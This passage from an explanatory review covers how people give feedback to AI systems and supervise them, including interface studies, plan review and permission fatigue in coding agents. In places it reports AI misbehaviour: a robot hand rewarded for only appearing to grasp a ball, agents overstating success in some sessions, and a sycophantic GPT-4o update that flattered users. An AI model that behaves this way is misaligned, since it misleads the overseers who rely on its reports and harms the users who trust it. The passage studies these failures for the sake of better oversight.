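Praise is also ambiguous. Of the 39 dog trainers, 15 mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 tended to reward the dog for being on the path at all, even when it was walking away from the house. Ho and colleagues suggest that these trainers may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" before teaching the whole route. A learner that takes praise to mean "that was the right step" would interpret the first group's praise correctly but not the second's, so it would need some way to identify which kind of trainer it has.

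### Assuming that people are good teachers

If people change their behaviour when they teach, a system might learn more by assuming that they are teaching. Milli and Dragan examined whether this assumption is wise. They distinguish a literal person, who acts to get what they want, from a pedagogic one, who acts to show the robot what they want. The robot can assume that it is watching either kind of person.

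In their example, a robot watches someone walk and must work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows that the pavement is fine. When grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to make the point. When it isn't, both keep to the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone take the pavement. The probability that grass is forbidden is then

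if the robot assumes a literal person: 1 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

if the robot assumes a pedagogic person: 1 / (1 + 0) = 1

If the person was just out for a walk, the robot that assumes they were teaching is certain of a conclusion that is wrong a third of the time. The robot that assumes they were just walking is less sure than it could be when they were in fact teaching, but its best guess is still right.

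Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff. Let U be that payoff, with the kind of person first and the robot's assumption second:

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

Each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes, so no other robot can do better with that person. This proves the first and last inequalities. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does. Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching is therefore never better, and may be worse, than mistaking teaching for ordinary behaviour.

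In the coloured-tile data from the 60 people, the robot had to infer which colours were safe. The literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one even with people who were trying to teach, though that difference could be chance. One reason seems to be that people teach inconsistently. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70 percent of the people asked to teach. In a simulation where people followed the model only that often, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

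That explains only part of the gap. A pedagogic robot with 90 percent accuracy would still have beaten the literal one, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) similarly reports that people can teach simple concepts by example almost optimally, but fail to teach simple reinforcement learners a short route through a grid.

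A more accurate model of people didn't help the pedagogic robot either. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people's actions better yet be worse for inferring what they want. Suppose a model predicts very accurately how often Ruth shortens sentences but doesn't distinguish whether she does so for style or to fit the page. A system using that model would still learn the wrong lesson from her edits.

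A system that learns from Ruth's edits should therefore be slow to infer a general preference from any one of them, and should give more weight to her explicit instructions. If she cuts a sentence because the page is full, a system that treats the cut as feedback might learn that she always wants shorter sentences.

### Feedback on something that didn't happen

People can also give sincere, well-expressed feedback on something the system did not do. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but on video it seemed to be holding it. People approved, so the system got positive feedback for the wrong behaviour.

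Lang and Forré propose treating feedback as a judgment of what the person believed had happened. If someone approved because they thought the hand had grasped the ball, the system can learn that grasping is good, even though it has not yet grasped anything. To do this, the system needs a model of the person's beliefs.

In their theory, a person values certain features of what a system does, and rates it by the features they believe are present:

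rating = sum over features of (believed strength of the feature × value of the feature)

Suppose Ruth cares about accuracy and warmth. She reads a warm draft with a wrong meal total, doesn't notice the error, and gives it 5 points. A system that credits the rating to the actual draft learns that warm, inaccurate drafts are worth 5. A system that knows she believed the draft was accurate learns that

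value of accuracy + value of warmth = 5

which is true but doesn't show how much each is worth. If she then gives 4 points to a cold draft that she also believes is accurate, accuracy must be worth 4 and warmth 1. The system has learned that she cares most about accuracy, although she failed to notice that the first draft was inaccurate.

This doesn't always work. If Ruth believes that every warm draft is accurate and every cold one careless, no number of ratings can separate warmth from accuracy. Lang and Forré call what remains unknown the "ambiguity". It disappears if the person's beliefs about different outputs vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur.

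Users' mental models of an assistant affect what they believe has happened. Suppose the assistant writes "All donors checked" above a list of thank-yous. Ruth, who imagines a colleague going through the records, may approve because she thinks someone has checked the names. Omar may read the words as part of the template and approve only of the layout. If both give a thumbs-up, the system can't distinguish their approvals without information about what each of them thought it had done.

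The proposal is theoretical and has not been tested on people. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can list all the features a person cares about or specify exactly what that person believes. They therefore require only a model flexible enough to represent the person's real beliefs along with others, and suggest building one from a large AI model. A mistaken model of Ruth's beliefs could do harm, for example if the system assumed she had missed an error that she had seen and decided to accept.

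### Changing the learner or instructing the person

A developer can ask people to give feedback in the way the system is designed to interpret it, instead of building a system that models people better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with a game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 point for a coin and 50 for reaching its goal. People learned the rules, then chose the route they preferred from each pair of short routes.

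A system that learns from these choices must assume something about how people make them. It usually assumes that people tend to prefer the route with the higher partial return, meaning the one that has earned more points so far. It could instead assume that they tend to prefer the route with less regret, meaning the one that comes closer to the best possible play.

The two assumptions can lead to opposite predictions. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal, and the best possible total is 45 points. Route A takes three moves to collect two coins and ends six moves from the goal. Route B goes three moves straight towards the goal and ends two moves away.

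| | Points so far | Points still available | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | −3 + 2 = −1 | 50 − 6 = 44 | 43 | 2 |
| Route B | −3 | 50 − 2 = 48 | 45 | 0 |

Both models turn the difference between the routes into a probability using the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x). The chance that someone prefers route A is then

by points so far: logistic(−1 − (−3)) = logistic(2) ≈ 0.88

by regret: logistic(0 − 2) = logistic(−2) ≈ 0.12

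If people choose B because it is heading for the goal, a system that assumes they judge by the points earned so far may wrongly conclude that they dislike coins. A user's rating of a draft can be ambiguous in the same way, because Omar might prefer the more polished of two drafts or the rougher one that would be easier to finish.

In one experiment, with about 40 people per group, the researchers displayed either the points so far or the regret for each route. They didn't tell people to use these numbers, but people's choices moved towards whichever measure they saw. In practice, a system can't display these numbers, because calculating them requires knowing what the person wants, which is what the system is trying to learn. The experiment also shows how easily a number on a screen can influence people's stated preferences. Everyone in the game knew the correct scoring, but a score displayed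 beside Ruth's draft might replace her own judgement.

Training people to use one of the measures is more practical, and it also worked in the game where they learned it, though each group had only ten people. Training people to judge by regret also helped the system learn what was worth pursuing, while training them to count the points scored so far gave comparatively poor results. When people moved to a different game, those trained to count points still tended to do so, but training in regret had no measurable effect. People trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating, and the researchers suspect they were tired. Changing only the question people answered was the easiest method, but its effect was reliable only for some measures and settings.

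Training is more worthwhile the more feedback a person will give. For a paid rater who makes 1,000 judgements, half an hour of training adds less than two seconds to each. For Ruth, if she rates ten drafts a year, it adds three minutes to each. Training makes sense for people who rate outputs for a living, but a product for small charities has to work with the feedback people already give.

Adapting the system to its users takes no effort from them, but they can't easily see errors in its model of them. If the assistant wrongly infers that Ruth likes short sentences, she will notice only that her letters have become abrupt. The system could limit the damage by taking instructions literally and changing its default behavior only after several similar edits.

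Users are unlikely to discover on their own how a system interprets their feedback. Most of the dog trainers couldn't get the reward-maximising dogs into the house, even with ten game days of practice and the promise of a bonus. But some useful facts take only one sentence to explain. If an assistant told Ruth that it would forget her correction when the conversation ended, she could save the rule about thank-yous in her own notes and paste it in next year.

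## Interfaces that improve corrections

Telling Ruth that the assistant will forget her correction takes one line on the screen. Designers have tried more ambitious changes, but most help with only one step of a correction. A comment box, for example, can help Omar say what is wrong with a paragraph, but only after he has noticed a problem. Nearly all of these designs also take users extra time or effort, so a fair test has to measure that as well as the benefit.

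### Help with wording

Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT to lower the four feedback barriers they had found in their interviews. It looks much like ChatGPT and runs on unmodified GPT-4o. They mention six added aids in their introduction but later describe seven.

| Aid | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| Inline comments and highlights | Mark a passage as good or in need of work, and attach a comment |
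| Undo and redo | Return to an earlier point without restarting the conversation |
| Feedback huddle | Open a side panel where the model asks short questions about a vague complaint |
| Quick actions | Send a saved instruction with one click |
| Feedback evaluation | Get suggestions for improving a message before sending it |
| Explanation | Ask which instructions the model followed and how it interpreted the feedback |
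| Split view | Compare two versions side by side |

Twenty people, all familiar with chatbots, used ChatGPT for one writing task and FeedbackGPT for another, spending at least 20 minutes on each. They chose from tasks that drew on personal experience, such as a fellowship application or a plan to improve their neighbourhood, so the model needed information that only the participants had. The researchers judged every message in which a participant gave feedback.

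| Average per person | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback that was actionable | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback that was clearly put | 78% | 85% |
| Characters per feedback message | 242 | 585 |
| Own rating of the finished text (out of 5) | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Own rating of productivity (out of 5) | 3.63 | 3.65 |

The improvements in goals, actionable requests and length are unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in clarity could easily be. People still sent messages such as "Need one more version". Adobe, where most of the researchers work, published a summary of the study. Its figures for the three improvements match the paper's, but it omits the results for clarity and for the finished texts. It also calls restarting a conversation "a common failure mode" of ordinary interfaces, although the paper reports only two people who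 restarted ChatGPT.

There are two reasons to be somewhat cautious about the figure for length. Sharma and colleagues use length to measure progressive feedback, which they define as feedback that builds on earlier rounds, but a long message may not do that. FeedbackGPT also adds each highlighted passage to the user's message, so if the count included those passages, some of the extra characters were the assistant's own words.

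Better feedback did not measurably improve the results. Participants rated their texts and their productivity almost the same with both systems, and no independent judge compared the texts. They did find it easier to give feedback with FeedbackGPT and felt better able to guide the AI. But several said it took more mental effort, and nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them.

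One possible reason is that strong models can often repair a text without detailed feedback, as they did in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment with planted errors. Another is that the aids do little to help people notice errors. With both systems, about half of the model's replies contained information without verifiable support, and users can't comment on a false claim they don't notice.

The trial tested all the aids together, so it can't show which of them mattered. In interviews, people credited the comments, which let them mark a problem without copying out the passage, and the huddle, which prompted them for details. In a comment, Ruth could highlight "Hartwell Foods" and type "gave nothing", which would be as precise as a much longer correction.

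### Making people think before they accept

A "cognitive forcing function" is a design that makes people think before they accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three versions with an AI system that suggested healthier meals. One made people decide before they saw the AI's answer and then let them change their minds. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the answer, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

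The 199 people in the analysis looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions. Some people saw its answer immediately with an explanation, some used one of the three forcing designs, and some had no AI. Most saw two different designs.

| | No AI | Immediate answer | Forcing designs |
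|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced reflection clearly reduced over-reliance, though people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Across all questions, it made almost no difference. A rough calculation from the table suggests why. The share of right choices when the AI was also right is

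(share right on all questions − 0.25 × share right when the AI was wrong) / 0.75

This gives about 72 percent with an immediate answer and 67 percent with the forcing designs. With the forcing designs, people avoided more bad advice but also seem to have missed some good advice. These designs are worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than missing a right one, as it might with a false claim in a donor report.

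The three forcing designs did not differ measurably. The experiment therefore supports slowing people down in some way, but not the advice to make them decide first. People found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses an interface based on what users like could therefore end up with one that makes them careless.

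The benefit of forced reflection may also depend on the user and the task. Buçinca and colleagues warn that it mostly helped people who enjoy hard thinking. That was true when people had to find both the ingredient to remove and its best replacement. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove, from 8 to 29 percent among those who enjoy hard thinking and from 9 to 26 percent among the others. Forced reflection may therefore help more people than the researchers suggest, provided the task isn't too difficult.

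In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forced reflection on work closer to Ruth's. They had 214 people review AI-generated plans and drafts for writing tasks, such as tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the five tasks contained a planted error. Participants first gave an opinion of the draft. Some then had to identify the assumptions behind a step in the plan, some had to imagine that an important step failed or changed, and some did both. A control group just clicked to proceed.

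The question about assumptions led to less over-reliance than the what-if question, but not measurably less than no question at all, although the abstract describes it as having "most effectively reduced overreliance". In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group's odds of accurate feedback were less than half of the control group's.

That analysis may contain a mistake, however. It also shows people as more accurate on the tasks with errors, while the unadjusted results show the opposite. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had counted inaccurate feedback as accurate, in which case the adjusted result would favour the assumptions question. The published results therefore don't establish whether that question helps. They are another reason not to rely on users' opinions, because people thought the what-if question was more helpful,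 although the group that answered it relied most on faulty drafts.

Forced reflection is easier to apply to a meal than to a four-page report. Ruth can't decide what the whole report should say before reading the draft, since that would mean writing it herself. But an assistant could ask her to look up the meal total and the opening date and enter them before it showed her the draft.

### Warning people about errors

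A warning takes much less time than a pause. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with invented medical images. People classified tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light. For each of the first 60 samples, an AI system gave a recommendation, which was always wrong for one of the six mixtures of cells. People then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

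In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others read that 80 percent were correct. The second and third experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

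| Experiment | Group | With the AI on | With the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told that 20% are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Told that 80% are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No information | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments suggest that warnings help. In the first, the group told about errors did measurably better than the group told nothing, but only in the second half of the samples with AI. The difference in results between the groups told "20 percent are wrong" and "80 percent are correct" could be due to chance, so the advice to stress errors rather than accuracy has less support than the paper implies.

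In the third experiment, the same general warning had no measurable effect while the AI was on, and people with the AI made about eight times as many errors on these samples as people without it. The AI helped a little with another mixture that people found hard to judge. But across all 60 samples, people with the AI still got about 6 percent wrong, compared with 3 percent for people working unaided.

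In the third experiment, 85 percent of the warned group and 81 percent of the unwarned group said they had noticed that the AI made mistakes, and both groups put its error rate at about 20 percent, close to the true figure of 17. They could hardly have learned much from the warning that they didn't find out anyway. They might have done better with a warning that named the mixture to watch for, like the specific warnings that Cabrera and colleagues tested.

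Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning made people less likely to keep repeating the AI's error once the AI was off. Their evidence is indirect, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. Only the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never had the AI.

A warning at least seems to do little harm when people can check the answer. In the first experiment, it did not make people reject more of the correct recommendations, although lessons in scepticism have sometimes had that effect. But those participants could see the cells, while Ruth would have to open her notes to check a date. A warning that appears above every draft won't help her decide when to do so.

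### Explanations that people can edit

To correct a system directly, a user needs to see what it bases its decisions on and be able to change that. In 2015, Kulesza and colleagues built this into EluciDebug, a program that sorts messages by topic. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) describes how EluciDebug highlights the words that led it to choose a topic and lists all the words it uses. The user can then explain to the program what it should do differently, which Kulesza and colleagues called "explanatory debugging".

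EluciDebug uses a method called naive Bayes, which multiplies the evidence from each word. For two topics A and B, the odds are

odds of A = (messages in A / messages in B) × product over words of (how common the word is in A / how common it is in B)

Suppose Ruth's program sorts messages into "volunteers" and "donors" and has 100 examples of each. "Saturday" appears in 40 of the volunteers' messages and 10 of the donors'. "Pledge" appears in 10 of the volunteers' and 20 of the donors'. A donor writes to confirm a pledge before Saturday. If only these words count, the odds that the message belongs under "volunteers" are

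1 × (0.40 / 0.10) × (0.10 / 0.20) = 2

The program therefore puts the message in the wrong place. Ruth can move it, which gives the program one more example of a donor's message with both words. But this lowers the odds in favor of the wrong place only to about 1.75, and she would have to move seven such messages before the program got the next one right. If she can see that "Saturday" caused the mistake and tell the program to ignore that word, the odds fall to 0.5 immediately.

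*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) reports that EluciDebug helped people understand the program better and adapt it to their needs more quickly. This fits the earlier experiment with AuPair, where people who improved their understanding were also more likely to find adjusting their stations worthwhile. However, people have to read and adjust the explanation, and a direct edit can introduce errors. If many volunteers write about Saturday shifts, ignoring the word will put some of their messages in the wrong place. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) reports that Kulesza and colleagues therefore advised letting users see the effect of a change immediately and reverse it.

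A chatbot is harder to edit in this way. EluciDebug showed the numbers it used to choose a topic, whereas FeedbackGPT's explanation button makes the model write an account of its answer afterwards. Sharma and colleagues expect such accounts to stay close to the answer, but their trial did not test the accounts' accuracy. Editing the account wouldn't change the calculation that produced the answer. A list of saved preferences is more like EluciDebug. If Ruth can open the list and find "prefers short sentences", she can delete it before the assistant shortens another letter.

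### Checking the plan before the agent acts

An agent that books flights or changes files can do harm before anyone sees the result, so many agents show the user a plan first. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), users can edit the plan directly or ask for changes in a message, and the agent starts only when they press "Accept Plan". The paper hypothesizes that this step clears up vague requests and lets people watch the agent less closely afterwards.

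A plan can reveal a misunderstanding while it is still easy to fix. If the assistant's plan for the donor report included the step "thank every company in the contacts folder", Ruth might realise that the folder includes companies that gave nothing. If the step were just "thank supporters", she would approve it and the report would contain the same wrong name.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested plan review with 248 people on six everyday tasks, including booking a flight and paying by credit card. Users who took part in planning and execution could repair flawed plans and fix mistakes during execution, which improved the results. But their involvement did not help them judge when to trust those results, perhaps because wrong plans looked plausible. It also took considerable mental effort and made them less confident, and in some tasks their edits made the plan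 worse. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, so current agents probably need fewer repairs, but their remaining mistakes may also be more plausible.

Professional programmers often review agents' plans quickly. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who used agents for software work. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or let them through, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another had skipped a section of a plan when reading it would have saved 30 minutes of work later.

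Skimming can be reasonable. Reading a plan saves on average

chance of a costly fault × chance of spotting it × time lost if it goes through

If one plan in five has a fault that would waste 30 minutes, and a reader spots half of these faults, checking a plan is worth only 0.2 × 0.5 × 30 = 3 minutes of reading. At the same rates, a fault that would waste ten hours justifies an hour. A good interface would prompt users to read closely only when an action could lose them a lot of time or be hard to undo, so that they don't get into the habit of pressing Enter without reading.

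Waypoint, built by Felder and colleagues, tries to direct users' attention within an agent's plan. It shows the agent's assumptions separately, and users can challenge them, edit a phase of the plan or add a test that the finished work must pass. Sixteen developers compared it with the plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. With Waypoint, they made more of their changes to what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer to how the plan was presented. They also felt more in control but spent longer on the review. The shift toward substance is a good sign, but feeling in control doesn't show that they caught more faults.

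Approving a good plan doesn't guarantee a good result. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of almost 17,000 runs of programming agents, in which appropriate plans helped, poor plans did worse than no plan, and agents often didn't follow their instructions. *Plover* (2026) addresses this by letting users change the plan while the agent works. It shows a proposed revision separately from the current plan, so users can judge it before accepting it and don't have to start again.

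How early users say what they want is a better measure of plan review than their approval. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a study of an agent that edits spreadsheets, classifies requirements by whether users mention them unprompted, in answer to a question, after seeing a plan, or only after seeing the agent's edits. If plan review works, users should state more of their requirements before the edits, without having to state more in total.

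### Tool or teammate

Designers could present a product with any of these features as a tool or as a teammate, and they disagree about which is better. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues for tools in *Human-Centered AI* (2022). He thinks systems can and should do a great deal automatically while people remain in control and responsible. For example, a digital camera sets the focus and exposure, but the photographer chooses the picture and can override the settings.

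The best evidence for this side is that Wiles and colleagues found people caught fewer errors when the AI was labelled an employee, though only in organisations that already listed AI agents on their org charts. Calling an AI a tool does not fully protect users either. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, people reported more trust in language models' outputs after watching a video that presented the models as tools than after one that presented them as companions.

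Advocates of human-AI teaming emphasize communication more. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) argue that people and agents need to establish "common ground" about the user's goal and how the agent will pursue it. They cite research showing that shared mental models, mutual trust and closed-loop communication are important to the success of human teams. In closed-loop communication, the receiver confirms what a message meant. They base their argument on this research and their experience of building agents rather than on a trial of their own.

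Some trials support the claim about communication. FeedbackGPT's users supplied more detail when prompted for it, and participants in Reis and colleagues' experiment wrote fuller symptom reports for a doctor than for a chatbot. The evidence for cohesion is weaker, since the word "teammate" did not improve performance in Walliser's experiments.

These arguments are fairly compatible, since the case for tools is mainly about who is responsible and the case for teaming is mainly about how information passes between the user and the system. Bansal and colleagues explicitly use "common ground" to mean practical agreement, and they don't suggest that agents understand things as people do. An assistant can ask what "warmer" means, repeat an instruction back and let the user point to a sentence without being presented as a colleague. One user of FeedbackGPT said it felt "more like interacting with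 a human because you can point somewhere".

Designers could keep the conversational interface and drop the assistant's name, job title and any claim to have feelings, probably with little loss in the quality of corrections. Most managers told Wiles and colleagues that they would coach a drafter even when it was labeled a tool, and labeling it an AI employee made no measurable difference. People wrote more to the travel bot when it had a warm label, but there is no sign the extra words were useful.

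Claims that a companion cares about its users can raise their trust in it, so a company that drops them could also lose customers to one that keeps them.

Dropping the word "I" as well could be a mistake. Google PAIR, which publishes a guidebook for designers of AI products, says that the first person shows people that they can talk to a system, but also leads them to expect it to understand language almost perfectly. Current assistants come much closer to meeting that expectation than earlier ones did. Users may still expect an assistant to remember things as a colleague would, but in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, "I'm not sure" improved people's answers without making the system seem more human.

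None of these experiments removed an assistant's name and job title while keeping the way it conversed the same. A trial could do so with four groups, all reviewing the same draft with planted errors. Two groups would use an assistant that asks questions, and two would use one that doesn't. In each pair, one group's assistant would have a name and job title, and the other's would have neither. Counting the errors people found and the errors left after their corrections would show whether questions help, whether the name and title do harm, and whether the effect of questions depends on the name and title.

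### Guidelines and the evidence behind them

Designers can't wait for every feature to be tested, so many follow published guidelines. Google PAIR's guidebook draws partly on dozens of the company's own studies, whose details are not public. Other researchers have published experiments relevant to some of its advice.

| Advice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Say what the product can't do | Warnings about specific kinds of error improved accuracy in some tasks. General warnings had mixed results. |
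| Explain the benefit, not the technology | Weak support. People who learned how a writing assistant worked did not write cover letters with fewer errors. |
| Let users change or reset what the system has learned | Some support from EluciDebug, which is much simpler than a chatbot. |
| Say what feedback will change, and when | Judgement. The guidebook reports no trial. |

The last piece of advice is sensible even without a trial, because users have no other way to find out what their feedback will change. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control* gives the example of a running app. The message "Your next run recommendation won't include hills" tells the runner what will change and when, which "Thanks for your feedback" does not. Ruth's assistant could say "I've removed Hartwell Foods from this report, but I won't remember this next time." Such messages must be true, and Google PAIR warns that some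 "show less of this" buttons only filter what appears on the screen and never change the system's later recommendations.

The guidebook also describes a choice between thumbs up and thumbs down as unambiguous, which looks more doubtful, because the people who trained virtual dogs used the same praise to mean different things. If Ruth gives the donor report a thumbs up, she may be approving the facts, the tone or just the shorter opening. A follow-up question about which of these she liked would take her a few seconds to answer and remove the need to guess.

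## Oversight of deployed systems by ordinary users

Ruth's thumbs up may also affect more than her own report, because a developer can use it to train the next model. People without technical training now oversee AI systems by rating answers, checking finished outputs, and supervising agents while they work. Each job requires them to notice different things and gives them different powers.

| Job | What the user has to notice | What the user can do |
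|---|---|---|
| Checking an output | A false or missing fact, or a draft that misses its purpose | Edit it, reject it or ask for another |
| Supervising an agent | A harmful or misguided action, ideally before it happens | Refuse permission, interrupt or redirect |
| Rating answers | Whether an answer was good as well as pleasant | Press a button and leave the rest to the developer |

### Checking a finished output

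Ruth has the most power when she checks a draft, because nothing reaches a donor until she sends it. Her difficulty is noticing what is wrong, which may be harder when the document looks finished.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its assistant Claude from one week in January 2026. About 12 percent of them produced a document, app, code or similar product. Users in these conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal than users in other conversations, and 13.4 points more likely to provide an example. But they were 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

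People may question a document less because it looks complete. However, Anthropic points out that they may also be testing an app or showing a draft to a colleague, which the conversation log would not show. Nor would it show a user checking a date in her own notes.

In a much larger analysis, *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found some kind of failure in 63 percent of them, and in 79 percent of those failures the user gave no sign of a problem. But most of these conversations, like those Shi and colleagues counted, had only one turn. Among longer conversations, the share of failures with no sign of a problem from the user fell to 50 percent. Some users who said nothing may also have noticed the failure and left. The 79 percent figure therefore shows how little developers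 can learn from complaints, but it is much weaker evidence of how many errors users miss.

Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent, and most of the remaining failures were still "invisible". The drop is good news, but the "invisible" label means little here because no user read the new answers, so none could have objected.

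### Supervising an agent while it works

An agent may take dozens of actions before it produces anything a user can read. The user can approve each action in advance, or let the agent run and interrupt it when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined which approach users of the coding agent Claude Code take.

Experienced users let an AI agent act without asking more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. People with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, compared with about 9 percent for more experienced users.

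If experience only made people more trusting, they should interrupt less. The increase in both suggests that they also learn when the agent is likely to need help, which would improve their functional model. But there are simpler explanations. Someone who reviews each action before it runs can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who disliked working this way may have stopped before reaching 750 sessions.

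It is even harder to tell from the records whether users see the agent as a colleague or a tool. A manager may leave an experienced employee alone until a project goes off course, and a baker may leave a mixer running until it makes an odd noise. Both would look the same in a log of approvals and interruptions.

More interruptions don't necessarily mean better oversight. Users most often interrupted Claude to give technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions), but 17 percent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 over four months while success on the hardest tasks doubled, so fewer interventions may mean that the agent has improved.

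Users would need to watch less closely if agents reliably asked for help. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask more often than people interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, people interrupted more often than the agent asked. The two groups of users differ, and the studies may also define a question differently. Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping includes requesting passwords and offering a choice between approaches. Users can't safely assume that an agent is on the right track just because it hasn't asked anything.

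An agent's report of its own work can also mislead users. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis of their data by the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents overstated their success in 1.8 percent of sessions. That is rare, but a user who can't read code may have little besides the agent's report to judge the work by.

### When approval becomes a habit

There is fairly strong evidence that asking permission for every action is not the safest design for a layperson. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98 percent if only 2 requests in 100 were dangerous.

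An experiment in the same article is more informative. An outside firm had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline, but it could also arise because people who click quickly get through more requests.

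The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Ruth would if an agent deleted her donor list. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. But even if people caught three times as many such commands when their own files were at risk, they would still miss more than half.

Users pay more attention to some decisions than to others. They rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code showed them, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but they are also easier for a layperson to judge than technical commands. The experiments on plan review found that people still miss faults.

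Experienced programmers seem to want an agent to check in occasionally, rather than constantly or never. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 of them, and 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. Their most common worry, mentioned by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested a display of an agent's steps. Participants looked up particular steps when they had a question instead of reading the whole record. This saves time, but it only helps with faults the user already suspects.

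### Does a layperson need to understand code?

Nearly all of these records come from programming, where people can test the results. One programmer interviewed for *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) first checked how many automatic tests passed, then tried the new feature by hand. A donor report, for example, has no such tests, so people may supervise agents less well outside programming than they do in these records.

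Knowing the subject may matter more than knowing how to program. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it. Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. An accountant who had never used Python could be rated an expert by stating the bookkeeping rules a program had to follow and catching a case it handled wrongly.

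In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people in other jobs. Expertise in the task made a larger difference. Across all sessions, novices reached verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people with at least intermediate expertise. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for others.

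Part of this link comes from how expertise was measured, because one sign of it was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. An approving message could also count as evidence of success, so a session counted as successful may contain an error that the user missed. The comparison still suggests that Ruth's knowledge of her donors would help her direct an agent, even if she never learns how it works inside.

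### Ratings and the flattering update to GPT-4o

A single rating has almost no effect on a model, but many ratings together can change how it responds to everyone. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

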